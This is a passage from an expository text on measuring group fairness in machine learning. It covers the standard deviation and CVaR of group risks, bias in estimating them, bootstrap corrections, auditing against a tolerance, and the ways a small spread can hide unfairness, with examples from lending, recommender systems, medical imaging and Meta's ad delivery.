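CVaR pushes the groups' average losses together, but the main results measure fairness by violations of equality of opportunity, the gap between the groups in how often the classifier recognises a true positive case. In the bank example, the method evens out the groups' average losses over all applicants, while the fairness score covers only those who would repay. The two gaps often rise and fall together, as they did here, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. An appendix shows that the difference in squared hinge loss between the groups also generally shrank as α rose.

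They did not include the standard deviation among the methods they compared. With two groups, however, their CVaR objective *is* the standard-deviation objective under another name. Their finite-sample formula weights the groups equally, and for two equally weighted groups it simplifies to

CVaR_α = average risk + min(1, α/(1 − α)) × σ

The settings from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore correspond to λ = 0.11, 0.25, 0.43 and 0.67. Every setting from 0.5 to 0.9 corresponds to λ = 1, where the score is the worst-group risk. So five of the nine settings have the same objective, and any difference between their results must come from tuning or numerical error. The experiments are decent evidence that a standard-deviation penalty with λ up to 1 works on two groups. They provide no evidence that CVaR is better than the standard deviation, because the two differ only when there are more than two groups or the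 groups have unequal weights.

In Williamson and Menon's experiment with nearly every person in a separate group, the sensitive attribute was a census weight that reflects how representative each person is. The classifier's margins (how far each prediction was on the right or wrong side) were more alike across people with α = 0.9 than with α = 0.1. But when every group contains one person, the objective is the average of the largest individual losses, which doesn't depend on the attribute, so replacing the census weight with income or a random identification number would produce the same classifier. To take income into account, the bank would have to group or smooth people with similar incomes. Williamson and Menon mention a smoothed estimate of the attribute's distribution as an option.

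### Semideviation and CVaR since 2019

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, tested the semideviation on more groups. Their method calculates a risk for each group within each true outcome, combines the groups into one risk per outcome, and then combines the outcomes. Each step adds κ times a semideviation to an average, with κ between 0 and 1.

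With two groups in shares p and 1 − p, the paper's penalty is κp(1 − p) times the gap between the groups' risks. For equal shares and κ = 1, this gives the standard-deviation objective with λ = 0.5. The penalty uses the order 1 semideviation, so it does not distinguish a favoured group from a neglected one. For more than two groups, the paper rewrites the penalty as a sum of differences between pairs, but the two forms are no longer equal. For example, three equally weighted groups with risks of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 have an order 1 semideviation of 0.017, while the corresponding sum over pairs is 0.022.

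Dentcheva and Tian measured fairness by dividing the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's, so 1 means equality. Over 100 runs on the Adult data with three racial groups, the ratio averaged 0.74 for an ordinary support vector machine and 0.88 for their method, which also had slightly higher classification quality. With sex as the attribute, the ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but an older method that limits covariance did equally well.

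A harder test trained classifiers on Californian data to predict who has public health insurance, then applied them in eight states, including California. With ten groups formed from sex and race, the ratio was 0.56 for the ordinary classifier, 0.67 for the one trained with the paper's method, and between 0.53 and 0.56 for the three other fairness methods. The gain came with almost no loss in average quality, although the paper's classifier did worse than the others in Texas, Florida and Georgia.

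When Dentcheva and Tian varied one κ at a time, the penalty on the semideviation across groups accounted for much of the improvement on the Adult data. Raising its κ from 0 to 1 increased the ratio from 0.76 to 0.84 for race. It made almost no difference on the insurance data, where the improvement came from the penalty on differences between outcomes, which evens out the classifier's errors on people with and without coverage. They did not test a standard-deviation penalty in place of the semideviation across groups, so the study does not establish which measure of spread works better in training.

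They also describe a mixture of the average and CVaR, (1 − κ) × average + κ × CVaR. When κ is below 1, every group keeps some weight, so no group's improvement is ignored. In their formula, α is the share of groups in the tail, so their α = 0.1 corresponds to Williamson and Menon's α = 0.9.

Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, use the same reversed convention. They prove upper limits on a predictor's true CVaR, given its CVaR on a sample. For a predictor drawn from a distribution fixed before anyone looked at the sample, and with a tail share of a, the allowance for chance is at most

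√( average over groups of ln(2n√m_s / δ) / (2a·m_s) )

where n is the number of groups, m_s is the number of people in group s, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. A predictor that has learned from the sample needs a further allowance for how far it has moved from the starting distribution.

For the bank's groups of 800 and 200, with equal weights, a = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.15. An observed worst-group error rate of 0.20 would guarantee only that the true rate is below 0.35. Focusing narrowly on the worst groups loosens this guarantee, because halving a multiplies the allowance by 1.4 and small groups contribute most of it.

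Atbir and colleagues built a training algorithm that minimises this limit directly. They tested it with each outcome class as a group, on datasets where some classes were rare, and with every example as its own group, but not with demographic groups. Grouping by class gave the best classification scores. But the setting with the tightest guarantee did not give the best classifier, because the limit is always tightest when the tail includes everyone. A bank therefore cannot choose α by looking for the tightest guarantee.

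Researchers have also adapted CVaR to quantities other than loss. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, compare how stable the explanations of a model's decisions are for different combinations of race and gender. They measure how much an explanation changes after a small change to the input, take the differences between pairs of groups, and give weight only to pairs that include a group with very unstable explanations. Their measure is related to CVaR but not identical to it, because their weights grow with the distance past the threshold, while CVaR gives equal weight to equal shares beyond it.

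### Where people use the standard deviation now

The standard deviation is still common in the evaluation of finished systems, especially recommender systems, which suggest films, music or jobs. The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a 2021 measure by Xu and colleagues that is close to Williamson and Menon's. For each item, it calculates the average error in predicted ratings within each group of users, then takes the standard deviation of those averages. The final score is the average of these standard deviations over all items. According to the survey, this measure also works for attributes with more than two values, whereas an otherwise similar one uses the difference between two groups.

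In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) compared the standard deviation with the range, the coefficient of variation and several other measures. They asked four language models to recommend films, jobs or music, with and without information about users' sensitive attributes. They scored the recommendations from 0 to 1 by how highly they ranked items the user later chose, then compared the average scores of groups defined by combinations of three attributes.

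On the music data, Ministral-8B had a standard deviation of 0.179 without the sensitive information and 0.178 with it. But its average score fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and its coefficient of variation rose from 0.63 to 0.84. The smallest standard deviation on this dataset, 0.091, came from the model and prompt with the lowest average score, 0.20, because groups that all receive poor recommendations cannot differ much. GLM-4-9B, whose average score was 0.46, did best on the coefficient of variation.

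The coefficient of variation is not a safe replacement for σ, though, because dividing by an average close to zero magnifies trivial differences. On the job data, where hardly any recommendations succeeded, it reached 4.5 for a model with an average score of 0.012. Reporting σ next to the average avoids both problems, since a reader can see when a small spread accompanies poor results.

Abbreviations in such comparisons also need checking, because "MAD" can stand for two different measures. Rampisela and colleagues report a MAD that is sometimes larger than the standard deviation, for example 0.067 against 0.055. A mean absolute deviation can't be larger than the standard deviation. Their figures are consistent with the mean absolute difference between *pairs* of groups, which has the same initials. In the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela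 (2025) complains that researchers often propose and adopt fairness measures without analysing their limitations, so that even the possible range of a score may be unclear.

In *FairSeg*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023) chose another measure of spread over the standard deviation. They published 10,000 eye scans for testing whether models outline parts of the optic nerve equally well for different groups of patients. Doctors use these outlines to look for glaucoma. Accuracy is measured by the Dice coefficient, which is the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, from 0 to 1. To reward both accuracy and fairness, they divide the overall score by 1 + Δ, where Δ is the sum of the distances between each group's score and the overall score. They considered using the standard deviation in place of Δ but objected that it barely changes the scores.

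For example, in the FairSeg team's results by race for one part of the nerve, the basic model scored 0.789 for Asian patients, 0.776 for Black patients, 0.844 for White patients and 0.829 overall. Δ is 0.109, which lowers the overall score to 0.748. The standard deviation of the three group scores is 0.030, which would lower it only to 0.805. The team's own training method raised the unadjusted score by 0.0032 and the score adjusted with Δ by 0.0051. With the standard deviation, the gain would be 0.0035, almost the same as the unadjusted gain.

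The complaint is fair, but it is more about the size of the penalty than the choice of measure. Δ is larger mainly because it adds up the groups' distances from the overall score, while the standard deviation averages them. Multiplying the standard deviation by 3.7 would give the basic model the same adjusted score as Δ does. A larger λ strengthens the penalty in training in the same way. Adding the distances also has the drawback that Δ grows with the number of groups. If every group is 0.05 from the overall score, Δ is 0.10 for two groups and 0.50 for ten. Tian and colleagues' adjusted scores are therefore not comparable between gender, which has two groups in their data, and race, which has three.

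Neither version addresses the weakness that patterns B and C expose, and the same dataset contains a real case of it. When Tian and colleagues grouped patients by preferred language, the basic model's score on another part of the nerve was 0.867 overall, 0.865 for English speakers, 0.908 for Spanish speakers and 0.884 for speakers of other languages. Δ is 0.059, which lowers the adjusted score to 0.819, and nearly all of it arises because the model scored higher for two small groups than for the majority. Only the English speakers fell below the overall score, by 0.002, so a measure that counted only shortfalls would have been close to zero.

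## How reliably can the standard deviation of group risks be estimated?

Even when two groups have equal true risks, chance almost always makes their observed error rates differ. Because σ cannot be negative, these chance differences do not cancel out, so the observed σ is too high on average. The excess is largest when the groups are small or their true risks are close.

### Spread from noise alone

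Suppose the bank tests its predictor on 100 people from each of two groups, and the true error rate is 0.20 in both. The *standard error* of an observed rate is its typical distance from the true rate, which here is √(0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.04. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057. This difference averages zero, but σ depends on its absolute value, which averages about 0.80 times the standard error, or 0.045. With equal weights, σ is half the absolute difference, so its expected value is about 0.023, although the true value is zero. Even with 10,000 people in each group, the expected σ would be 0.0023.

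The bias shrinks when the real gap is large compared with the noise, because chance then rarely reverses the order of the groups. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other. If both true rates are 0.50, the expected measured gap is 1.99 percentage points. If the true rates are 0.50 and 0.55, the expected measured gap exceeds the true gap of five points by 0.04 points.

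This uneven bias can distort a comparison of two models. Suppose an old model has no true gap and its replacement has a true gap of five points. Noise inflates the old model's observed gap much more, so the expected difference between the observed gaps is only about three points. Averaging the comparison over ten reporting periods cuts its scatter by two thirds but leaves the bias unchanged, so the estimates cluster more tightly around three points instead of the true five.

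### The size of the bias

The bias is easiest to calculate for the variance, σ². Write each observed risk as the true risk plus a chance error, L_s + u_s. The squared gap between the observed risks is then

(L_0 − L_1)² + 2(L_0 − L_1)(u_0 − u_1) + (u_0 − u_1)²

The middle term averages zero because the chance errors do. The last term averages SE_0² + SE_1², the sum of the squared standard errors, because the errors in the two groups are independent. With equal weights, σ² is a quarter of the squared gap, so

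expected observed σ² = true σ² + ¼(SE_0² + SE_1²)

Lum and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, the expected observed variance is the true variance plus the average squared standard error. They use the sample formula, which divides by the number of groups minus one. For two groups, this doubles both the variance and the excess compared with dividing by the number of groups.

The correction subtracts the variance that sampling error adds to the observed group risks, which the analyst estimates from each group's squared standard error. For an error rate, the squared standard error is estimated as the observed rate times one minus that rate, divided by the number of people in the group. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the analyst reports zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies have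 long used it to measure how much the studies truly differ.

Suppose the bank observes error rates of 0.16 and 0.24 in its two groups of 100. The uncorrected σ² is 0.0016 and the estimated excess is 0.0008, so the correction lowers σ from 0.040 to 0.028. With observed rates of 0.18 and 0.22, the estimated excess is larger than the uncorrected σ², so the corrected σ is set to zero.

The corrected variance estimate is unbiased only if the estimates of the squared standard errors are unbiased, and only before the analyst replaces negative values with zero. The squared standard error estimate above is slightly too low on average, by 10% in a group of ten people. Dividing by one less than the number of people removes this bias.

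Taking the square root introduces another error. If the two groups of 100 have equal true risks, the corrected σ is zero in about two samples out of three and averages about 0.010, which is much closer to the true value of zero than the uncorrected average of 0.023. When the true risks clearly differ, the corrected σ tends to be too low. For the original sample of 800 and 200 applicants, if the true error rates are 0.10 and 0.20, the observed σ with equal weights averages almost exactly the true 0.050, while the corrected σ averages about 0.047.

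The correction is therefore most useful with many groups, where the noise adds a fairly predictable amount to the variance. For two groups, the bank can report the signed difference between the error rates, which is unbiased, with an interval around it. The smaller group usually determines the interval's width. In the sample of 800 and 200, the standard error of the difference is 0.030. Testing another 800 people from group 0 would reduce it only to 0.029, but testing another 200 from group 1 would reduce it to 0.023.

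### How resampling adds the noise again

Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups. In half of their scenarios, the model's true accuracy was 80% in every group. In the other half, it rose in equal steps from 10% to 90% across the groups, a true variance of 0.055. Either every group had 50 people, or group sizes ranged from 10 to 90.

If the model is equally accurate for every group and each group has 50 people, the expected observed variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, or a standard deviation of almost six percentage points, even though the true standard deviation is zero. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the corrected variance was centred on the true variance in all four scenarios.

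They then used the bootstrap, a common way to get an interval around an estimate. The analyst draws a new sample with replacement from each group's data, keeping the group's sample size the same, and recalculates the variance. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the method works, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true value, so Lum and colleagues counted how many did.

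| True accuracy and group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The single correction fails here because each resampled rate contains two doses of noise. Chance has already scattered the observed rates around the true ones, and resampling scatters the new rates around the observed ones. For a group of n people with a true rate of μ, the variance of a resampled rate is

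2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

This is almost twice the original μ(1 − μ)/n. When the groups have equal accuracy and equal sizes, the resampled variances average about 0.0063. The single correction removes half of that, leaving about 0.0032, although the true variance is zero. With 100 groups, the resampled variances differ little, so the whole interval lies above zero.

The double correction subtracts the value of the formula above, with each resampled rate in place of μ. Because square roots preserve order, the bank can take the square root of each end of the interval for σ² to get an interval for σ with the same coverage, but taking the square root of the point estimate can introduce bias.

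### An apparent disparity in the Adult data

Lum and colleagues also trained a classifier on the Adult census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It classified 87.3% of the test set correctly. They measured the variance of its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identified, across five racial groups and eight age groups. The oldest age group was 0.1% of the test set, about 15 people, and its true positive rate is calculated only from the high earners among them.

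The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which would have suggested a clear disparity. The double-corrected intervals included both zero and positive values, so the data were consistent with the classifier serving the groups equally and with a disparity between them.

These intervals treat the classifier as fixed. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, note that researchers rarely quantify uncertainty about fairness, and propose a bootstrap that also accounts for uncertainty from training. It resamples the data, splits each sample into a training part and a validation part, and resamples the training part many times, fitting a new model each time. The spread of the results indicates how fair the next model trained the same way is likely to be, which matters to a bank that retrains its predictor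 regularly.

### Testing against a tolerance

Comparing the observed σ directly with ε produces many false alarms. For the two groups of 100 with equal true error rates, equal weights and ε = 0.02, the predictor fails if the groups' error counts differ by five or more, which happens about 43% of the time.

An interval for σ allows three verdicts instead of two. The predictor passes if the whole interval is at or below ε and fails if the whole interval is above ε. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive. Ceross and Zhu use a similar rule for changes in a gap. For the bank's 800 and 200 applicants, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.041 to 0.159. With population shares as weights, the interval for σ runs from 0.016 to 0.064. The observed σ of 0.04 passed at ε = 0.05 and failed at ε = 0.03, but both results are inconclusive under this rule because the interval contains both thresholds.

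Passing can require a lot of data. With 100 people in each group and error rates near 0.20, σ could be as high as 0.055 even if the two observed rates were identical, so a sample of that size could not establish that σ is at most 0.02. About 770 people per group would be just enough if the observed rates were identical. The bank would need about 2,100 people per group to give a perfectly fair predictor an 80% chance of passing.

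If ε represents the inequality the bank is willing to accept, it should not grow because the bank tested fewer people. So although an auditor could use a larger ε for smaller samples, much as Agarwal and colleagues loosen their constraints during training to allow for sampling error, it is better to keep ε fixed and allow for noise only when deciding whether a predictor fails. In the groups of 100, that means failing the predictor when the observed σ is above about 0.075 and calling any lower value inconclusive.

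Recent papers on auditing differ over whether to test for a tolerance or for exact equality, and they usually test one group's disparity at a time rather than σ. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes disparities that an auditor can detect from disparities that are unacceptable in practice, and tests whether a disparity in a direction chosen beforehand exceeds an allowable level. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses a tolerance to flag individual groups, but it certifies a model as fair if the intervals for the groups' disparities contain zero. Small samples give wide intervals, which are more likely to contain zero, so a bank could pass by testing too few people.

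With many overlapping groups, some will appear to exceed the tolerance by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap to find a threshold that limits the chance of even one false finding across all the groups. Like the rule of Kearns and colleagues, it weights each group by size, so a small group has to exceed the tolerance by much more than a large one to cross the threshold.

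### Small and intersectional groups

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how small for tests of whether a group gets favourable decisions as often as everyone else. If a model refuses half of the population, it has to refuse at least nine people in a group of ten before the difference is statistically significant. If it refuses 90% of the population, even refusing everyone in a group is significant only when the group has at least 35 members. The paper's method uses an ordinary large-sample test when there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian interval otherwise. Both test whether the disparity is zero, not whether it is within a tolerance.

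*Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness methods for early-warning systems, contains a typical example of weak evidence. Its test set included 42 people of unknown gender. After one method adjusted the predictions, the true positive rate in this group was 0.667, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.88. The reported rates imply that this figure is based on 12 correct predictions among 18 people.

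Two recent methods address scarce data. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) adds unlabelled records, whose outcomes are unknown, to a small labelled set, which can make estimates of group differences more precise. One of its simulations used 100 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled records. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead counts only the part of a disparity that noise cannot plausibly explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. For the bank's gap of 0.10, that distance is 0.041. This prevents false alarms about tiny groups, but it also ignores any group whose interval is wide enough to include zero, even if the predictor performs badly for that group.

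### One test for many groups

An auditor who wants to know only whether a disparity exists can pool evidence across groups. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) applies CVaR to the groups' distances above or below the average. The test estimates the variance between groups instead of the CVaR itself, because if the CVaR is at least ε, the variance must be at least (1 − α)ε². It reports a disparity when the estimated variance is at least half that amount. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.9, the variance threshold is 0.0005, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.022.

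One way to remove the noise is to replace each group's squared error rate with the share of pairs of different people in which the model is wrong about both. If the model is wrong about two people in a group of ten, the squared error rate is 0.04, but only one of the 45 pairs consists of two errors, a share of about 0.022. Squaring the rate overstates the squared risk on average because it also pairs each person with themselves. Leaving out those pairs is equivalent to Cochran's correction, which subtracts the unbiased estimate of the squared standard error.

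The auditor does not need data on every group. A group with fewer than two sampled people has no pairs, but the method scales up the other groups' contributions to compensate. For fixed ε and α and equally weighted groups, the number of people required grows with the square root of the number of groups, whereas a test of the largest distance from the average needs a number proportional to the number of groups. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 therefore multiplies the required sample by about 10 instead of 100.

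In simulations with 1,024 groups and only 300 people, the method separated fair from unfair models much better than a test of the largest distance. But the disparities were very large. The favourable-decision rate was 5% in a fifth of the groups and 50% in the rest, which gives a σ of 0.18 if the groups have equal weights.

The test has two drawbacks for a bank with a tolerance. It distinguishes a CVaR of zero from one of at least ε, but comes with no guarantee for values in between, where most real predictors probably lie. It also does not identify the badly served groups, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that it may overlook a rare group that is absent from the sample.

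### Guarantees without assumptions about the losses

The bank's intervals rely on a bell-curve approximation for the observed error rates, which is poor for small groups. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, make no assumptions about the shape of the loss distribution. They calculate lower and upper limits on each group's risk that, with high probability, all hold at once, then find the largest difference between groups that these limits allow. For two groups, they subtract each group's lower limit from the other's upper limit and take the larger result.

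Combining separate limits is safe but gives a looser limit than necessary, because it allows for the worst chance error in both groups at once. Even with bell-curve limits, the upper limit on the bank's gap rises from 0.159 to 0.187 if each group's interval has 97.5% confidence, so that both hold at least 95% of the time. With equal weights, the upper limit on σ rises from 0.080 to 0.094.

Deng and colleagues list the variance between groups among the measures their approach covers, but in their experiment on groups they bounded the largest difference between median losses. They used a model that detects toxic online comments, with four groups defined by race and gender. With 100 comments per group, the observed difference in a smoothed median was 0.00004. Their upper limit was 0.016, compared with 0.075 from an older method. Their limit on the average loss was looser, at 0.327 against an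 observed 0.204. Since σ depends on average losses, a similar guarantee for σ would probably be too loose to test a tolerance of 0.02 with samples of this size.

Ceross and Zhu's simulations show that methods with a guarantee can make audits less conclusive. They compared methods on the example in which a new model raises the gap from zero to five points, with a margin of half a point and ten reporting periods. Bootstrap intervals contained the true change in only 12% of 2,000 audits, but 58% of the audits correctly reported an increase and none reached a wrong conclusion. A conservative method that combined separate limits for each rate gave intervals that always contained the true change, but all 2,000 audits were inconclusive.

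## What can a small standard deviation hide?

Suppose the bank tests so many applicants that it knows σ almost exactly, and σ is close to zero. σ is calculated from only one number per group, the average loss, so it can't reflect anything that averaging removes. Earlier sections showed that σ treats unusually high and unusually low risks alike, and that weighting groups by population share gives small groups little influence. σ can also be zero for a predictor that few people would call fair.

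### Differences within a group

The law of total variance relates σ to the spread of individual losses:

variance of individual losses = variance of the group risks + average variance within groups

The total variance of the losses is σ², the variance of the group risks, plus the average variance within the groups. For example, under the zero-one loss, two equally weighted groups might have risks of 0.10 (group 0) and 0.20 (group 1). A quantity that is either 0 or 1, with average m, has variance m(1 − m), so the total variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The variances within the groups are 0.09 and 0.16, which average 0.125. The remaining 0.0025 is σ², so σ is 0.05. The difference between the groups accounts for only about 2% of the variance in losses, although group 1's error rate is double group 0's.

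With the zero-one loss, the within-group term depends only on the group's risk, so it shows little about how errors fall on individuals. Suppose the bank's predictor has a 20% chance of being wrong about each member of group 1, or suppose it is always wrong about the self-employed, who are a fifth of the group, and always right about the rest. The variance within the group is 0.16 in both cases. To tell them apart, the bank has to estimate each applicant's chance of an error from what it knows about them. That chance is 20% for everyone in the first case, and either 0% or 100% in the second.

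A measure used in a legal settlement has a similar gap. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed with the US Department of Justice to limit demographic differences in who sees its housing advertisements. The measure compares each group's share of an ad's impressions (the number of times the ad appears) with the group's share of all ad impressions in the audience the advertiser targeted, then adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. The settlement calls this "variance", but it is not statistical variance. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the measure for gender would be zero even though 99 more men than women had seen the ad.

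Rampisela and colleagues studied how often a small spread between groups hides a large one between people. They compared language models as recommender systems and calculated the standard deviation across individual users as well as across groups. The film data had 620 test users in 12 groups, formed from gender, three age bands and whether the person worked. For GLM-4-9B without sensitive information in the prompt, the standard deviation was 0.055 across groups and 0.330 across individuals. The average score was only 0.231, because about 62% of users chose none of the ten films the model recommended.

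The systems also ranked differently on the two standard deviations. Of the eight model and prompt combinations tested on the film data, this one had the smallest standard deviation across groups but the largest across individuals. Llama-3.1-8B, with the same kind of prompt, had the smallest standard deviation across individuals (0.262) but also the lowest average score (0.140), so a small spread again accompanied poor results.

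Sampling noise alone could explain the entire spread between the 12 groups. The median group had 31 users, and if scores within it vary about as much as they do overall, its average has a standard error of roughly 0.06. There may therefore be no systematic difference between the groups, even though individual users' results certainly differed.

Whether that is unfair depends on why they differed. Some people's taste in films is hard to predict, and some borrowers default because of an unforeseeable accident. Averaging over a large group removes most of this luck, which is a good reason to compare averages when looking for systematic disadvantage. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that individual and group fairness can rest on the same egalitarian principles, and that they seem to conflict because people apply measures without asking where the unfairness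 arises. On this view, the bank need not equalise everybody's losses, but it should find out why it always refuses the self-employed.

### Different kinds of error

Suppose three quarters of each group would repay, and the predictor misclassifies 10% of each group. In group 0, every mistake is a loan to somebody who defaults. In group 1, every mistake is a refusal of somebody who would have repaid. The error rates are equal, so σ is zero, but the bank approves 85% of group 0 and 65% of group 1. Among people who would have repaid, it refuses nobody in group 0 and 13% in group 1.

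Real data are rarely so extreme, but the group with the higher overall error rate can still differ from the group that suffers more from a particular error. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained a classifier to recognise high earners in the Adult data. The overall error rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men. But the classifier missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, while it wrongly labelled 3.3% of the other women and 11.1% of the other men as high earners. The difference in missed high earners is small enough to be chance. Still, the overall error rate doesn't help anyone worried about a system that underestimates women's salaries, because it makes men look like the disadvantaged group.

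Williamson and Menon can reply that the loss should already reflect which error is worse. Let u_s be the share of applicants in group s who get a loan and default, and v_s the share whom the bank wrongly refuses. With costs a and b for the two errors, the subgroup risk is

L_s = a·u_s + b·v_s

and two groups have equal risks when

a(u_0 − u_1) = b(v_1 − v_0)

A small standard deviation of group risks is only one condition on two kinds of error, so extra bad loans in one group can offset extra refusals in the other, whatever positive costs the bank assigns to the two errors. The costs only determine how many of one error it takes to offset the other.

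One could accept that result. If the costs are right, the groups suffer equal total harm, and equal total harm is what the definition requires. But the person refused a loan gets nothing from the loan that somebody else in the same group could not repay, so the objection about differences within a group returns. The costs also depend on whose interests the bank counts. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, measure benefits to the person affected, and give the lowest value to someone who deserved a favourable prediction and did not get one. Someone who gets a favourable prediction without deserving it has the highest. Suppose these two errors count as −1 and +1, and correct predictions as 0. The average benefit in the example is then +0.10 in group 0 and −0.10 in group 1, so groups with identical error rates are 0.20 apart. (Default can ruin a borrower's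 credit record, so +1 is too generous for a bad loan, but a smaller number would still leave a gap.)

Williamson and Menon use the same loss for the average risk and its spread. Definition 3 allows any loss, though, so the bank can minimise its own costs and apply the limit on σ to a loss that represents the applicants' interests. To keep the two errors from offsetting each other at all, it can calculate σ separately for people who would repay and people who would default. In the example, with equal weights, the two figures are 0.067 and 0.20 instead of zero.

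Requiring both to be small is a relaxed version of equalised odds, but the bank might also want calibrated scores, meaning that in each group about 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a classifier cannot be calibrated in every group and also satisfy several criteria of this kind exactly, unless it is perfectly accurate or the groups repay at the same rate. No choice of loss removes this conflict, so the bank has to decide which property matters more.

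### Equal risks that are equally high

A predictor with a risk of 0.40 in both groups has a σ of zero. With equal weights, a predictor with risks of 0.10 and 0.12 has a σ of 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.005, the first passes and the second fails, although the second makes far fewer mistakes in both groups. Any measure that depends only on spread has this problem, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. The objection is that if equality is valuable in itself, making the better-off worse off is in one way an improvement, even when nobody gains.

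Heidari and colleagues give an example in which model A predicts a salary of 0.8 for each of five people, and model D predicts 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. A is better on equality alone, since its standard deviation is zero and D's is 0.18. But D raises the average from 0.8 to 1.0 and leaves only one person worse off, by 0.02. They propose choosing the model that a cautious person would prefer without knowing which of the five they would be. To compare models this way, they average b^α, where b is each person's benefit and α is between 0 and 1, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. At α = 0.5, A scores 0.894 and D scores 0.996. Between two models with the same average benefit, this measure still favours the more equal one.

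Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods treat fairness as a small gap between groups, and that in practice they often close the gap by making every group worse off or by lowering performance for the better-served groups. For example, a hospital could equalise its cancer detection rates by missing more cancers in the group with the higher rate.

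Meta's settlement shows what can happen when a regulator limits spread without protecting the overall level. Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's system for reducing differences and one without. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget. For race, the system brought the settlement's measure from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs. But it also cut the average number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. In four of the six hair product pairs they examined more closely, the ad reached fewer people in both groups with the system than without it.

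There were only six pairs, and the two copies of each ad went to different random audiences, so chance may have affected individual pairs. The evidence for the overall fall in reach is stronger. The fall was also avoidable, because when Imana and colleagues tested splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, the ads reached more people in every group than with Meta's system, at a lower cost. They suggest that Meta could add a constraint to keep total impressions from falling.

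Williamson and Menon's training objective contains a similar safeguard, because it minimises average risk along with σ. The predictor with two risks of 0.40 scores 0.40 at any λ. The one with 0.10 and 0.12 scores 0.11 + 0.01λ, so the worse predictor gets the lower score only when λ is above 29. This is a good reply to the critics as long as λ stays below the monotonicity threshold. Above it, the objective can improve when a group is made worse off, as in the earlier example with λ = 2. The safeguard is also absent when an auditor checks only σ, and a strict limit on σ can rule out the better predictor regardless of its average risk.

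### When does equality require harm?

In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) work out when a designer could have a reason to raise both groups' errors. They measure fairness by the absolute gap between two groups' expected losses, which ranks predictors the same way as σ with fixed weights. They look for the *fairness-accuracy frontier*, the set of achievable outcomes for which no other achievable outcome lowers both groups' errors and the gap between them at once.

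The answer depends on the information the predictor uses. Suppose the best predictor for group 0 has a risk of 0.10 for group 0 and 0.20 for group 1, while the best predictor for group 1 has risks of 0.17 and 0.14. Each group has a lower risk than the other under its own best predictor, and Liang and colleagues call such information *group-balanced*. The bank can then equalize the risks at about 0.154 by choosing between the predictors at random for each applicant, using the second 77% of the time. Compared with using only the first predictor, this raises group 0's risk and lowers group 1's. Liang and colleagues prove that with group-balanced information, a concern for fairness can never justify a change that raises both groups' errors.

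Now suppose that the best predictor for group 1 gives it a risk of 0.18 and the other group a risk of 0.12. The information is then *group-skewed*, because group 1 has the higher risk even under the predictor that suits it best. Narrowing the gap further cannot help group 1. Some points on the frontier have a smaller gap but higher errors for both groups, and a designer who cares enough about equality would choose one of them. Liang and colleagues do not endorse that choice, but they include it because they want the frontier to cover a wide range of views.

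If the predictor can use group membership, the bank can set each group's predictions separately. Every point on the frontier then gives the worse-served group its lowest achievable error, so the bank can move towards equality only by making predictions worse for the other group, which is levelling down.

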